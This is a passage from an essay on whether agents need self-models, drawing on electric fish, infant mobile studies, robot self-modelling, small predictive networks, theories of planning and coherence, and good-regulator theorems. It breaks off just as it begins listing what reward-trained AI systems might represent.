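An animal needs to calibrate the signal only when it has to subtract its own effects while continuing to sense the world, and when those effects change within its lifetime. If it can ignore sensory input for a brief interval, a fixed signal is enough. It may not need a signal at all. *Timing Actions to Avoid Refractoriness* describes another group of electric fish that send no corollary discharge to the early stages of sensing, and instead time their pulses to suit the sensory system's responsiveness.

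Even where the argument holds, one could reply that the capacity to calibrate must itself be inborn. Bell's fish could learn a negative image because signals about the command already reached the right neurons, and because the connections there already changed in the right direction when command and input coincided. If the fish had to learn this rule too, it would need another rule for learning it. I think this reply is correct, but it doesn't refute most of the argument. The inborn circuit gives the fish a way to find out what a command does, but the fish still has to learn it, much as a rat has to learn what sugar-water is worth when it is thirsty, even though it was born ready to enjoy drinking.

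Bell's experiment also suggests that the fish registers something closer to "this goes with my command" than to "I caused this". The pulses that its brain learned to cancel came from Bell's equipment, not from the fish's own organ. The fish's command triggered the equipment, so in one sense the fish still caused the pulses. But its brain would have learned the same cancellation if Bell had somehow predicted each command and delivered the pulse independently. In ordinary life, a pulse that goes with the fish's command is almost always one that the fish caused.

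### The sense of agency in people

Human beings do more than cancel the effects of their actions. They usually also have a sense that they did something. According to the *comparator model*, this sense comes from the same machinery:

1. The brain issues a motor command and keeps a copy.
2. A forward model uses the copy to predict what the person will see, hear and feel.
3. The brain compares the prediction with what arrives.
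4. If they match, the person experiences the effect as their own doing. If they don't, it seems to have come from elsewhere.

Some of this machinery is well established. *Cerebellar Purkinje cells combine sensory and motor information* (2024) reports recordings from two monkeys as they tried to move their heads but couldn't. Cells in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, combined sensory and motor signals, and a model that pooled about 40 of these cells could account for how the brain cancels the sense of self-produced head movement. *Roles for cerebellum and subsumption architecture in central pattern generation* (2023) describes a familiar example in humans, experiments in which people tickled themselves through a setup that could separate the touch from the movement that produced it. The greater the separation, the more ticklish the touch felt.

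The link between cancellation and a feeling of agency is less certain. *Building a robotic self* notes that people have little or no sense of agency when somebody else moves their arm. The link does explain this, since without a command there is no prediction to match. Giannini, Nierhaus and Blankenburg (2025), in *Investigation of sensory attenuation in the somatosensory domain using EEG*, say only that predicting one's own sensory input might be partly responsible for perceiving oneself as an agent.

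An experiment that Daniel Wegner and colleagues published in 2004 counts against the model. Participants watched themselves in a mirror with their own arms out of sight, while a person hidden behind them reached forward and made a series of gestures where the participant's arms would normally be. Participants who heard an instruction for each gesture just before it happened reported a stronger feeling of controlling the arms than those who heard nothing. They hadn't moved, so there was presumably no motor command to compare with what they saw.

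Hearing "wave" may have made people imagine waving, and imagining a movement may produce a weak prediction. But defending the model this way gives up the idea that the prediction comes from a copy of a command the person has issued. It seems more likely that people judge what they have done from several sources, including what they were thinking of just beforehand. The model also doesn't explain clumsiness well. If you reach for a glass and knock it over, the result doesn't match your prediction at all, yet you have no doubt that you did it.

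### Infants who can move a mobile

Infants can't report whether they feel in control, so researchers look for signs of it in how they move. The main method began in the 1960s, when the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier wanted to keep her baby son occupied while she studied. She used a silk belt to tie his foot to the mobile over his crib, and he kicked more. A reviewer of her early work dismissed the result as "something a cockroach could learn", according to *Making the World Behave* (Sen and Gredebäck, 2021).

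In the standard version, the experimenter records an infant's kicking for three minutes, connects one leg to the mobile with a ribbon for nine minutes, and then disconnects it for three more. In the original study, two-month-olds doubled or tripled their rate of kicking within a few minutes of being connected. Later work found that the increase was specific to the connected leg and switched legs when the experimenter moved the ribbon, which general excitement can't explain.

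The effect is less reliable than its fame suggests. Sen and Gredebäck list studies that excluded between 15% and 50% of their infants for failing to learn, and they report that several research groups had trouble publishing because they couldn't get infants to learn reliably. They also report that studies disagree about the age at which infants begin to favour the connected limb.

Even if the increase is real, it may not show that infants have discovered their power over the mobile, although many researchers long took it as evidence of this. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues tested the inference by building a simulated infant, which they called a babybot. According to *Infants and Mobiles* (Xu and Triesch, 2026), the babybot treated the mobile's movement as a reward and learned to repeat whatever actions produced it. It had no representation of cause and effect, yet the limb connected to the mobile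 came to move more than the others, just as in real infants.

This could happen through a rule that, whenever the mobile moves, strengthens the tendency to move whichever limbs have just moved. The connected limb is always among them, and each of the others only by chance, so the tendency to move the connected limb grows fastest. The habitual rat learns in the same way, with food in place of the mobile's movement. The rise in kicking therefore doesn't show a sense of agency. It doesn't rule one out either, since *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (2025) reproduces the same rise with a simulated infant that does predict the results of its actions.

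### When the mobile stops responding

The two kinds of learner should differ once the experimenter disconnects the ribbon. The babybot's rule doesn't make it kick more when kicking stops moving the mobile. An infant who expects a kick to move the mobile might kick more for a while, to find out what went wrong or to get the mobile moving again. Psychologists call this surge an *extinction burst*, and the babybot didn't produce one.

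Zaadnoordijk and colleagues then looked for the burst in real infants between 3 and 4.5 months old and recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes. After the disconnection, some infants showed a *mismatch negativity* about 200 to 350 milliseconds after they began a movement. This brain response typically follows a violated expectation. Only the infants with this response showed a pronounced burst, which was specific to the limb that had controlled the effect. Xu and Triesch take this to mean that the burst comes from a mismatch between what the infant predicted and what happened.

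Xu and Triesch have built a simulated infant on this idea. It doesn't treat the mobile's movement as a reward. For each limb, it compares the distribution of outcomes when that limb moves with the distribution overall, and the size of the difference is the limb's causal score:

$$C = \sqrt{\int_0^1 \big[\,q_{\text{move}}(\tau) - q(\tau)\,\big]^2\, d\tau}$$

Here $q(\tau)$ is the outcome that a fraction $\tau$ of all outcomes fall below, and $q_{\text{move}}(\tau)$ is the same quantity for only the moments when the limb moves. Suppose the connected limb moves half of the time, and the mobile's movement measures 5 when the limb moves and 0 when it doesn't. Then half of all outcomes are 0 and half are 5, but when the limb moves they are all 5. $q$ and $q_{\text{move}}$ differ by 5 for half of the values of $\tau$, so the score is $\sqrt{25/2}$, or about 3.5. For a limb with no connection to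 the mobile, $q$ and $q_{\text{move}}$ are the same and the score is 0.

The score would also be 3.5 if the mobile moved all the time *except* when the infant kicked. A learner that treats the mobile's movement as a reward would come to kick less, but the simulated infant would kick more, because kicking changes what the mobile does. That difference would be worth testing in real infants. The model's account of the burst is less informative, because Xu and Triesch added a term that makes the simulated infant act more when an outcome surprises it, which guarantees a burst.

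The burst in infants is also open to doubt. One study found that the extra kicking after disconnection wasn't specific to the connected leg. Bednarski, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Infants in Control*, suggest that the kicking may sometimes express frustration that the show has stopped, which an infant could feel without thinking it had caused the show. Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*, tried the same test with sounds, using a toy monkey that copied an infant's noises and then fell silent. The 30 infants, aged five to six months, vocalised more and more while the monkey answered. After it stopped, their vocalising seemed to rise and then fall, but the pattern wasn't statistically significant. The analysis excluded another 25 infants, nearly all because they became upset.

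Even a clear burst would show only that an infant expected the mobile to move after a kick, not whether the infant used a copy of the command to recognise the kick. It might instead recognise a kick by the feel of its moving leg. *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy* (2023) says that detecting the connection requires a copy of the command or a prediction based on one. An experimenter could test this by gently moving the infant's leg while the ribbon was attached. If infants expected the same response from the mobile whoever moved the leg, they would have learned what follows a leg movement but not yet what follows their own action.

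### Stillness as evidence

Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, tracked the feet of 16 infants aged three to four months and added a phase in which the experimenter made the mobile turn. The infants' foot movement fell by 34% in that phase, when it should have risen if the sight of a moving mobile simply excites infants. During the most active minute after the experimenter connected one foot to the mobile with a ribbon, that foot travelled about 10.1 metres, compared with 6.4 metres in the first minute. After the experimenter removed the ribbon, the foot travelled 10.3 metres a minute.

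Sloan and colleagues think this counts against the idea that the mobile's movement rewards kicking, but I'm only partly convinced. A reward strengthens the action that produces it, so we wouldn't expect infants to kick more when the mobile turned regardless of what they did. Their continued activity after the ribbon came off is more suggestive, but it didn't clearly rise further. A reward learner that unlearns slowly would also stay active for a while, and this last phase averaged only about a minute and a half.

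They also observed that infants connected to the mobile tended to move for about three seconds and then pause for two or three. If an infant kicked without stopping, the mobile would never stop either, and the infant couldn't find out whether it would have moved anyway. Pausing lets the infant see what the mobile does when the infant isn't kicking, just as a rat needs moments without pressing to find out whether food comes regardless.

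Some infants also changed abruptly. One boy nearly doubled his rate of movement about 95 seconds after the connection, while a girl who met the usual standard for learning had increased her kicking only gradually over six minutes. In Scientific American's *How Do Babies Realize They Can Influence the World?*, the researchers say that one child doubled her activity without showing any sign of having discovered the connection. This supports the lesson of the babybot, since a total count of kicks can hide quite different kinds of learning. But Sloan and colleagues go further and describe the sudden change as the emergence of conscious agency. A jump in movement could mark a moment of insight, but it could also occur when a learning process that builds on itself speeds up.

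### Control without a sense of control

Bednarski and colleagues asked whether infants can control an action, meaning adapt it to changed circumstances, rather than whether they have a sense of agency. They chose eye movements because infants can direct their eyes well before they can direct their hands.

Forty-five infants aged 6 to 10 months each saw a series of pictures. Each picture contained two objects, such as toys or animals, either at the top left and bottom right or at the bottom left and top right. After five seconds, a plain coloured cover hid the picture. An eye tracker then removed a small square of the cover wherever the infant looked, so the infant could uncover the picture by looking around. The infants looked more at the corners where the objects were, and they changed corners when the arrangement changed. An infant who only liked making the cover disappear could have looked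 anywhere.

This is better evidence of flexible behaviour than a rise in kicking, because a single rewarded habit such as "look to the top left" would fail on half of the trials. It is less clear that the infants were trying to uncover anything. They may have looked where they remembered seeing something interesting, and once part of a toy had appeared, it would have drawn their eyes anyway. Bednarski and colleagues say that they tested control and not whether infants perceive themselves as agents. A system could have control without perceiving itself as an agent, and this is probably true of a reinforcement learner that plans.

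### Robots that model their own bodies

Engineers can learn what a system needs to adjust its model of itself by building one that does. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that worked out how its body was put together. It made a movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then searched for simulated bodies that would have tilted in the same way, and usually found several. The robot next made the movement for which these candidates' predictions differed most, since the result would eliminate the most candidates. After 16 such movements, it used the best remaining candidate to work out a gait in simulation, then walked that way in reality. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a different gait.

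A robot with a fixed model would have kept trying to walk on the missing part, so calibration was clearly useful here. The engineers supplied the list of body parts, the simulated physics, the search procedure and the aim of moving forward, and the robot inferred how the parts fitted together. It never had to work out which movements were its own, because nothing else moved it. Its self-model was a model of its body, which leaves open whether more complicated behaviour needs more than that.

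### Small networks that affect their own input

*From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) studied a network that had to separate its own effects from the world's. The network had fewer than 100,000 adjustable parameters and carried an internal state of 192 values from each moment to the next. Its world consisted of four fluctuating signals, which it tried to predict, and its actions added something to one of them.

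To measure how much the action mattered, Ye compared two predictors that differed only in whether they received the action as an input:

$$\text{agency gain} = \text{error without the action} - \text{error with it}$$

Suppose the action adds either 2 or −2, at random. A predictor that doesn't know the action can do no better than guess 0, so its squared error is 4. A predictor that knows the action can be exactly right, so the gain is 4. But if the action always adds 2, the uninformed predictor soon learns to expect it and the gain falls to 0, as it would for an infant that never stopped kicking. When Ye trained networks directly to increase their agency gain, the networks settled on a nearly constant action, and the gain almost disappeared.

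The first interesting result is a gap between using an action and encoding it. Ye found that a network could allow for its own actions when predicting, although a simple readout of its internal state detected only 12.3% of the moments at which it had recently been acting. Then Ye gave the network one more input, a running record of its own activity:

$$\text{trace}_t = 0.95 \times \text{trace}_{t-1} + 0.05 \times |a_t|$$

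The figure rose to 56.5%. This is not very surprising, because the extra input is a record of recent action. If a network has been acting steadily at strength 1 and then stops, the trace is still at about 0.08 after 50 steps. But the result is a concrete example of what the fly and fish examples only suggest, that a system can compensate for its own actions without having any state that another part of it could read as "I did that".

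Ye also tested whether such a state lasts, using an extra training signal to make two networks encode whether they were currently acting. In one, the network's own state determined the action, while in the other, random noise with similar statistics replaced the action. The networks learned to encode this with accuracies of 95.3% and 91.9%, respectively. After Ye removed the extra signal, the first network's accuracy was still 94.9%, while the second's fell to 53.9%, close to chance. Ye concludes that a self-representation lasts only when it is causally useful for prediction.

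That conclusion fits the electric fish, whose negative image fades when there is nothing left to cancel. But the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it appears from the numbers. Ye froze all of the network's weights during the final test, so the second network can't have unlearned a useless encoding at that stage. The test shows whether the network's ongoing activity still carried information about the action. In the first network, that activity also produced the action, which may be enough to keep the two related. The comparison changed both where the action came from and whether encoding it was useful, so it can't show which change mattered.

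The system is also very simple. Most of the results come from a single random starting point, the signals are easy to predict, and in most of the experiments the action takes effect immediately. Ye reports that the network could distinguish its own effects from those of others but couldn't identify which other agent had caused a change. Results like these can show that a system built from certain parts can have a given ability, but not that animals or large AI systems work the same way. Ye also describes the network as a system that knows it is the one predicting, which a readout of its state can't establish.

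Han (2026), in *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work*, rebuilt Ye's comparison of predictors in another small simulated agent and asked what detecting one's own agency is good for. One version of the agent used the agency signal to control slow, lasting learning, and the other didn't. Their agency gains were almost identical, at 0.828 and 0.825. Both avoided a harmful action while they could consult a memory of past episodes, but after Han erased that memory, only the version with slow learning kept avoiding it. The design nearly guaranteed this result, since the other version had nowhere else to store what it had learned. Still, it illustrates how a system may register what it has caused but go on behaving as before unless something else in it uses that information.

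## Whether coherent behaviour needs a self-model

One of Han's agents registered its own effects without making lasting use of them, which raises the question of why a system would need information about itself. One common answer is that this information keeps its behaviour coherent. A system with several goals has to stop them from interfering with each other, and it may seem that it can do this only by keeping track of what it is doing and what its goals are.

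### Coherence, success and consistent preferences

*Coherence* is the degree to which a system's actions do not undermine one another. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, gives the example of a person at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep their friends' respect, which they would lose by gorging. They could settle on a large plate or a modest one. It would be incoherent to give up respect for food at one moment and food for respect the next, because they could end up both hungry and embarrassed.

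A system can be coherent without succeeding. A rat that presses a disconnected lever gets nothing, but none of its presses undoes the others.

Coherence also differs from having consistent preferences, though the two are related. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a coin to swap a fruit for one they prefer. They start with an apple. They pay a coin to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. They preferred each new fruit to the one they gave up, yet they again have an apple and have three fewer coins. A trader could repeat this until the person ran out of money.

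Inconsistent preferences lead to self-defeating behaviour here only because somebody offers the trades. Someone whose preferences are consistent at every moment can still undo their own work if those preferences change. A person who ranks saving above spending every morning, and spending above saving every evening, never has a cycle of preferences, but they may still pay a bank fee twice a day to move the same money back and forth.

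### Where unity of purpose comes from

Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that theories of agency differ in whether they guarantee any coherence. On an instrumentalist view, a system has whatever goals best predict its behaviour. Suppose a robot repeatedly carries a box from room A to room B and back. The goal of having the box in B predicts only half of this behaviour. An instrumentalist might conclude that the robot wants to keep the box moving, or that it has no goal at all. Both interpretations avoid giving the robot two goals that defeat each other. Biologists also assume coherence when they make sense of an organism's evolved traits by treating it as a rational agent.

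A realist could open the robot and find two states that take turns guiding it, one standing for the box being in A and the other for its being in B. Each state has its own content, perhaps because of what training preserved it to do, so the two goals need not be compatible. Shea therefore thinks realists should also require an agent to have mechanisms that trade off its goals in a stable way. The better these mechanisms are at this, the more of an agent the system is. Shea treats this as a matter of degree because people are often incoherent too. Such mechanisms matter more as a system's ways of choosing become more elaborate, because there are then more ways for one action to undo what another was meant to achieve.

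The requirement seems reasonable, because a planner that could find the best route to any single goal but switched goals every few seconds would make little progress towards any of them. But Shea asks only for mechanisms that have the *effect* of a stable trade-off between goals. Such mechanisms need not represent the system, or even that its goals conflict.

### A heater and a cooler

Suppose a room has a heater that runs below 21 degrees and a cooler that runs above 19. At 20 degrees both run. If the heater adds heat at one kilowatt and the cooler removes it at the same rate, each cancels 24 kilowatt-hours of the other's work a day. The room stays at a pleasant temperature even though the two devices work against each other, so this is also success without coherence.

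If a wire connected the two devices so that whichever was running kept the other switched off, they would no longer conflict at 20 degrees. On a cold day, they would still undo each other's work more slowly, because the heater would warm the room to 21 and stop, and then the cooler would bring it back down to 19. A timer that kept each device off for an hour after the other stopped would end that too, because the room would cool by itself and the heater would come back on long before the hour was up.

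Living things use similar arrangements. The hormone that stops a sea slug from eating while it lays eggs serves the same function as the wire. Stored values can also produce coherence. A learner that chooses by comparing numbers can't have a cycle of preferences, because if apples have a higher value than bananas, and bananas than cherries, then apples have a higher value than cherries. None of these systems has a state that represents the system as a whole or the fact that it has goals.

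By Ward's test, the wire's voltage is a trigger and not a representation, because it can only hold a switch open. One could argue that the wire still gives the system a very small self-model, since its voltage indicates what one part is doing and controls another part. But by that standard any coordination between two parts would involve a self-model, and the claim that coherence needs one would be nearly trivial.

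In each of these cases, an engineer, natural selection or a training process dealt with the conflict in advance. The argument for a self-model is stronger when this is impossible because the system has too many goals, or because its goals change too often or take too long to reach.

### Goals that change

In *On Being Someone*, Ismael (2014) asks what separates the things a person does from the things that merely happen to him. Elsewhere, Ismael distinguishes self-organising systems from self-governing ones. A school of fish is self-organising. Each fish responds to its neighbours, and the school turns together although nothing in it represents the school. A self-governing system combines information from its parts into a single model that includes the system itself, and uses that model to decide what to do. A ship's crew does something similar when it marks the ship's position on a chart.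 The crew can use the same chart for a new destination, whereas the school might need new rules for every fish.

Changing needs are a more specific reason to have a self-model. Suppose somebody who has just eaten is deciding whether to pack a sandwich for a long walk. The sandwich is worth 1 to them now and will be worth 10 when they are hungry, and the effort of carrying it subtracts 3. If they use their present appetite, packing it is worth 1 − 3 = −2, so they leave it behind. If they predict their hunger, packing it is worth 10 − 3 = 7, so they take it. To choose correctly, they have to represent a want they don't yet have. A squirrel can store nuts by instinct without representing any future want, but only because its ancestors also faced winters.

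### Plans and policies

The philosopher Michael Bratman uses plans to explain coherence over time. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, describes this account in order to criticise it. A plan is a stable state that controls what a person does, and once they have adopted it they need a special reason to reconsider. Plans are useful even when little is at stake. A driver heading for San Francisco can take Highway 101 or Highway 280, and the driver's values may not favour either. A driver who reconsidered the route at every junction might keep switching between them.

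A simple plan need not involve a self-model, since a stored instruction to take the 101 would be enough. But Bratman also describes *self-governing policies*, which are standing plans about how much weight to give one's own desires and other motives. Millgram compares them to a hiring committee's decision to give a lot of weight to an applicant's research area and none to their rank. A person might resolve to give no weight to their wish for revenge. This policy represents the person's own motives and helps control what they do, so it is part of a self-model. It is also a good example of someone accepting or rejecting a goal as their own.

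Bratman proposes such policies to solve a problem with Frankfurt's account, in which a person identifies with a desire when they want to be moved by it. It is unclear what makes this second want the person's own, and adding a third would raise the same question. Bratman stops the regress by requiring that a policy include an endorsement of its own role and not conflict with the person's other self-governing policies.

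Bratman offers this as one model of self-government and allows that other psychological structures might also produce it, so his account doesn't show that coherence over time requires a self-model. Millgram doubts that so much unity is desirable. People specialise, and they sometimes leave one specialism for another in which different things count as reasons. If a person's deepest policies about what matters turn out to be wrong, those policies can't guide them to better ones. Millgram therefore thinks that human agency is normally segmented.

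David Velleman gives self-understanding an even more central role, arguing that people act so as to make sense to themselves. Someone who walks into the kitchen and can't remember why will often stop until they have worked it out. Someone who expects to go running at six has a reason to go, because they would find staying at home harder to understand. On this view, the self-model helps cause the actions it predicts.

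This would tend to make behaviour coherent, since conflicting actions are hard to make sense of. But it would also favour whatever fits a person's picture of themselves, and somebody who thinks of themselves as scatterbrained can easily make sense of abandoning yet another project. It is also too sophisticated to explain why a rat's actions mostly fit together.

### One choice at a time

The conference abstract *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* contrasts Bratman's view with one it attributes to Chandra Sripada, on which a long project is only a series of decisions about what to do now. Someone who spends half a day assembling a wardrobe, for example, need not be carrying out an earlier decision. At each point, the next step looks best because a finished wardrobe is still worth having, and memory only has to supply the facts and values for that judgement.

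The abstract argues against this view with the example of an unpleasant task that somebody must do before Friday but can put off each day. Waiting increases the risk that something will prevent them from doing it at all, and people can in fact plan such a task for early in the week and then do it.

An example with invented numbers makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose that the task takes 10 units of effort, that missing the deadline costs 100, and that each night there is a 5% chance of something happening that makes the task impossible. On Sunday, Monday looks like the best day to do it. But suppose that effort counts double on the day itself. On Monday, the task then costs 20 if the person does it immediately, whereas putting it off until Tuesday seems to cost only

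$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 100 = 14.5$$

So they put it off, and put it off again on Tuesday and Wednesday. On Thursday they do it, if they still can. By Sunday's standards, the average loss is 22.8 instead of 10.

| Day | Cost of doing it today | Cost of waiting, if they expect to do it tomorrow | Cost of waiting, if they know it will be Thursday |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Monday | 20 | 14.5 | 22.8 |
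| Tuesday | 20 | 14.5 | 18.8 |
| Wednesday | 20 | 14.5 | 14.5 |

Someone who can predict their own procrastination uses the last column. They see on Monday that if they put the task off, they won't do it until Thursday, so they do it at once.

A series of momentary choices can therefore produce the same result as a plan, but in this example only because the person predicts their own later choices, which requires a self-model. A plan requires less, because a person who stores an instruction on Sunday to do the task on Monday, and doesn't reconsider, will do it without predicting anything about themselves. One might expect nearly the opposite from the usual debate, in which plans are part of the case for a self-model.

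The abstract considers several explanations that a defender of reinforcement learning might give. One is that anybody who does the task on Monday didn't really mind doing it, which makes resisting temptation impossible by definition. Another is that the person works out that the risk is growing and adopts a rule for controlling their own choices. The abstract rejects both, but the second seems more promising, and the last column of the table is a simple version of it.

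### The good regulator theorem

Some mathematical results might seem to settle whether a self-model is necessary. The best known is in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They consider a regulator whose actions, together with the state of some other system, determine an outcome. They call the regulator optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how spread out they are. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action when the system is in the same state.

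The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, with different outcomes. It could then make the outcomes less spread out by shifting some probability towards the more common one, so it wasn't optimal. For example, two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, but changing the probabilities to 60% and 40% lowers it to 0.97 bits. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its actions in a given state only where this doesn't affect the outcome, and the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in a given state.

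The good regulator theorem is much weaker than its title suggests. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that a regulator could satisfy the theorem by doing the same thing in every state. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* similarly objects that the regulator could just copy the state of a complicated system. Low entropy in the outcome also doesn't guarantee that the outcome is good, since a heater that kept a room at exactly 45 degrees would count as optimal.

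Even if the title were right, a regulator would have to model only what it regulates, and Conant and Ashby concluded that a successful brain must model its *environment*. Brains also regulate bodies, as when a cow's brain keeps its blood at a steady temperature. By the theorem, the brain would then have a "model" of the body, but only in the sense that what the brain does depends on the body's state. The model would include nothing about the cow's goals or choices.

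Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a different theorem that covers systems which regulate themselves. They count an agent as a good regulator if, from a suitable starting point, it and its environment stay within some set of good states for ever. An observer can then interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment by listing, for each of the agent's internal states, the states the environment might be in. These lists change as the agent's sensors respond, in the way a careful reasoner's beliefs would. They form a model of the environment even when the agent regulates only its own internal state.

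Virgo and colleagues stress that these beliefs depend partly on the observer's choices and may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that a good regulator has the kind of inner representation a realist is looking for.

### What capable agents must model

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that can pursue many goals. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can fully observe its state and get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of each action's outcomes are fixed. The agent is given a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible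 chance.

If all this holds and $n$ is greater than 1, anybody who knows the agent's policy can work out the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method amounts to offering the agent bets. Suppose a lever delivers a pellet 70% of the time and the agent must press it ten times. Its goal is to commit to either "at most 6 pellets" or "more than 6 pellets" and be right. An ideal agent commits to more than 6, which has a 65% chance. If the dividing line is 7, it commits to at most 7, which has a 62% chance. An observer can infer from this switch that the lever delivers a pellet about 70% of the time. Longer sequences give more precise estimates. If $P$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.075 for $n = 101$ and 0.0075 for $n = 10{,}001$.

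Richens and colleagues tested a similar method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. They also proved that an agent whose goals all concern the next step needs no such model. The main theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

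Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, had already proved a related result about agents that cope with changes to their environment. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a new treatment, and who must judge their risks without trial and error. Suppose an agent knows which change has occurred and makes the best choice after every change in a large family of changes. For almost all the tasks they consider, its choices then reveal the causal relations among all the variables that affect its success. If its choices are good but not optimal, they reveal these relations approximately. The proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment.

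Neither theorem yields a model of the self. The model in the 2025 theorem gives the probability of each next state if the agent takes a certain action, but it doesn't predict which action the agent will take, and the goal comes from outside the agent. The 2024 theorem covers changes to the environment's variables but not to the agent's own decision, and its causal model includes only those variables. If the environment's state includes the agent's body, these models may include the body too, but they represent it like any other object.

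*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the 2025 result to agents that choose partly at random and do well only on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also allows for randomness. Nayebi shows that agents with a limited view of their environment need a memory that distinguishes between pasts that call for different bets. But Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test.

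That remark suggests that an agent might need a self-model when its success depends on predicting its own later choices, as in the task before Friday. To do well across many such tasks, it might have to carry information about those choices. None of these papers proves such a theorem, and in some cases a sticky plan would still be an alternative.

### Networks that predict themselves

Researchers can also give a system a self-model and see what changes. *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (2022) reports that the benefit to a robot of having a model of its own body grows linearly with the number of independent ways the body can move.

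Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify handwritten digits, small colour pictures or film reviews. Some of the networks also had to predict the activity of their own hidden units. Training aimed to minimise

$$L = w_c L_c + \frac{w_s}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat a_i - a_i)^2$$

where $L_c$ measures the classification error, $a_i$ is the activity of hidden unit $i$, and $\hat a_i$ is the network's prediction of it. The weight $w_s$ sets how much self-prediction counts. They trained each version ten times.

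The networks that predicted themselves became simpler: the weights in their final layer were less spread out, and they effectively used fewer parameters, according to a statistical estimate. In most cases the reduction was larger when self-prediction counted for more. Accuracy usually changed little, though it rose slightly for film reviews. The digit networks with only 64 or 128 hidden units did not learn to classify well when $w_s$ was 20 or 50, presumably because self-prediction interfered.

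Premakumar and colleagues say the simplification occurs because training can change $a$ as well as $\hat a$. Suppose that a hidden unit's activity is equally often 0 and 10, and the network always predicts 5. The squared error is 25. If the activity were equally often 0 and 2 instead, and the network always predicted 1, the error would be only 1, although the network would be no better at predicting which value came next. Training can therefore reduce the error by making the network's activity easier to predict. Premakumar and colleagues speculate that a similar effect could help cooperating animals, such as lions hunting together, to anticipate one another.

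But behaviour can be predictable without being coherent, as when a robot always carries a box back and forth. Premakumar and colleagues' classifiers also had no conflicting goals and didn't use their self-predictions to control anything. The researchers removed the self-prediction outputs before measuring complexity. They compared the networks only with ones that had no extra task, so some other extra task might have simplified them too. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes a method that seems closer to what control would require, in which a network learns to predict how altering its parts would affect its functioning.

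### Agents that infer their own "pain"

Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, built agents that did use an estimate of their own state. Each agent moved around a grid of 7 by 7 squares and scored 1 for every step it spent on the square with food. It was a Q-learner, but it learned from a reward called "well-being":

$$\text{well-being} = \text{happiness} - w \times \text{pain}$$

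"Happiness" was a weighted sum of up to three parts: the score, how the outcome compared with what the agent expected, and how it compared with a fixed standard. The agent registered a "noxious" observation when happiness was negative and a "harmless" one otherwise. "Pain" was the probability, given all observations so far, that the agent was in a hidden state called "pain".

In the model of normal pain, a noxious observation has a probability of 0.8 in the pain state and 0.1 outside it. The probability of pain starts at 0.223, so after one noxious observation it rises to

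$$\frac{0.223 \times 0.8}{0.223 \times 0.8 + 0.777 \times 0.1} \approx 0.70$$

In the model of chronic pain, a noxious observation has a probability of 0.6 in both states. Observations therefore give no information about which state holds, and the probability of pain stays at about 0.78 whatever happens to the agent.

Petrowski and Gašić searched through 312,130 reward functions for each environment and compared the best agents of each type over 300 runs. In one environment the food stayed in place for a life of 2,500 steps. In the other, lives lasted 5,000 steps and the food moved to a different corner every 1,250. These are some of the average scores:

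| Environment and parts of happiness | No pain | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Food stays, score only | 1,859 | 2,280 | 2,266 |
| Food stays, comparison with a fixed standard only | 2,272 | 2,269 | 2,270 |
| Food moves, score only | 1,587 | 3,102 | 4,143 |

Petrowski and Gašić conclude that an agent performs better when it models one of its own unpleasant states. A simpler explanation may be that the penalty itself improves performance. The agent with chronic pain doesn't track its own state, because its estimate never changes, and it receives the same penalty at every step. Yet it does about as well as the agent with normal pain when the food stays in place, and much better when the food moves.

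A constant penalty can help a Q-learner explore. Its estimates usually start at 0, and whatever it tries turns out worse than that, so the actions it hasn't tried look better. This would also explain why pain didn't help when happiness already depended on comparing each outcome with a fixed standard, since that comparison subtracts a constant too. Petrowski and Gašić say that chronic pain comes close to a constant deduction, and acknowledge that their agents had only a simple method of exploring.

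The agents with normal pain did score higher in some comparisons. When the food stayed in place and happiness depended on both expectations and the fixed standard, they scored 2,311, against 2,300 with chronic pain and 2,291 with none. In that case, tracking a changing internal state raised the score by about half a percent compared with a constant penalty.

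## What reward-trained AI systems represent: the reward, the goal or neither

Petrowski and Gašić chose the reward for their agents, but an engineer who chooses a reward doesn't thereby choose what the trained system will represent. The system might have:

- only useful habits
- a representation of some outcome that went with reward during training, which may not be the outcome the engineer had in mind
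- a representation of the process that hands out the reward, such as a grader.

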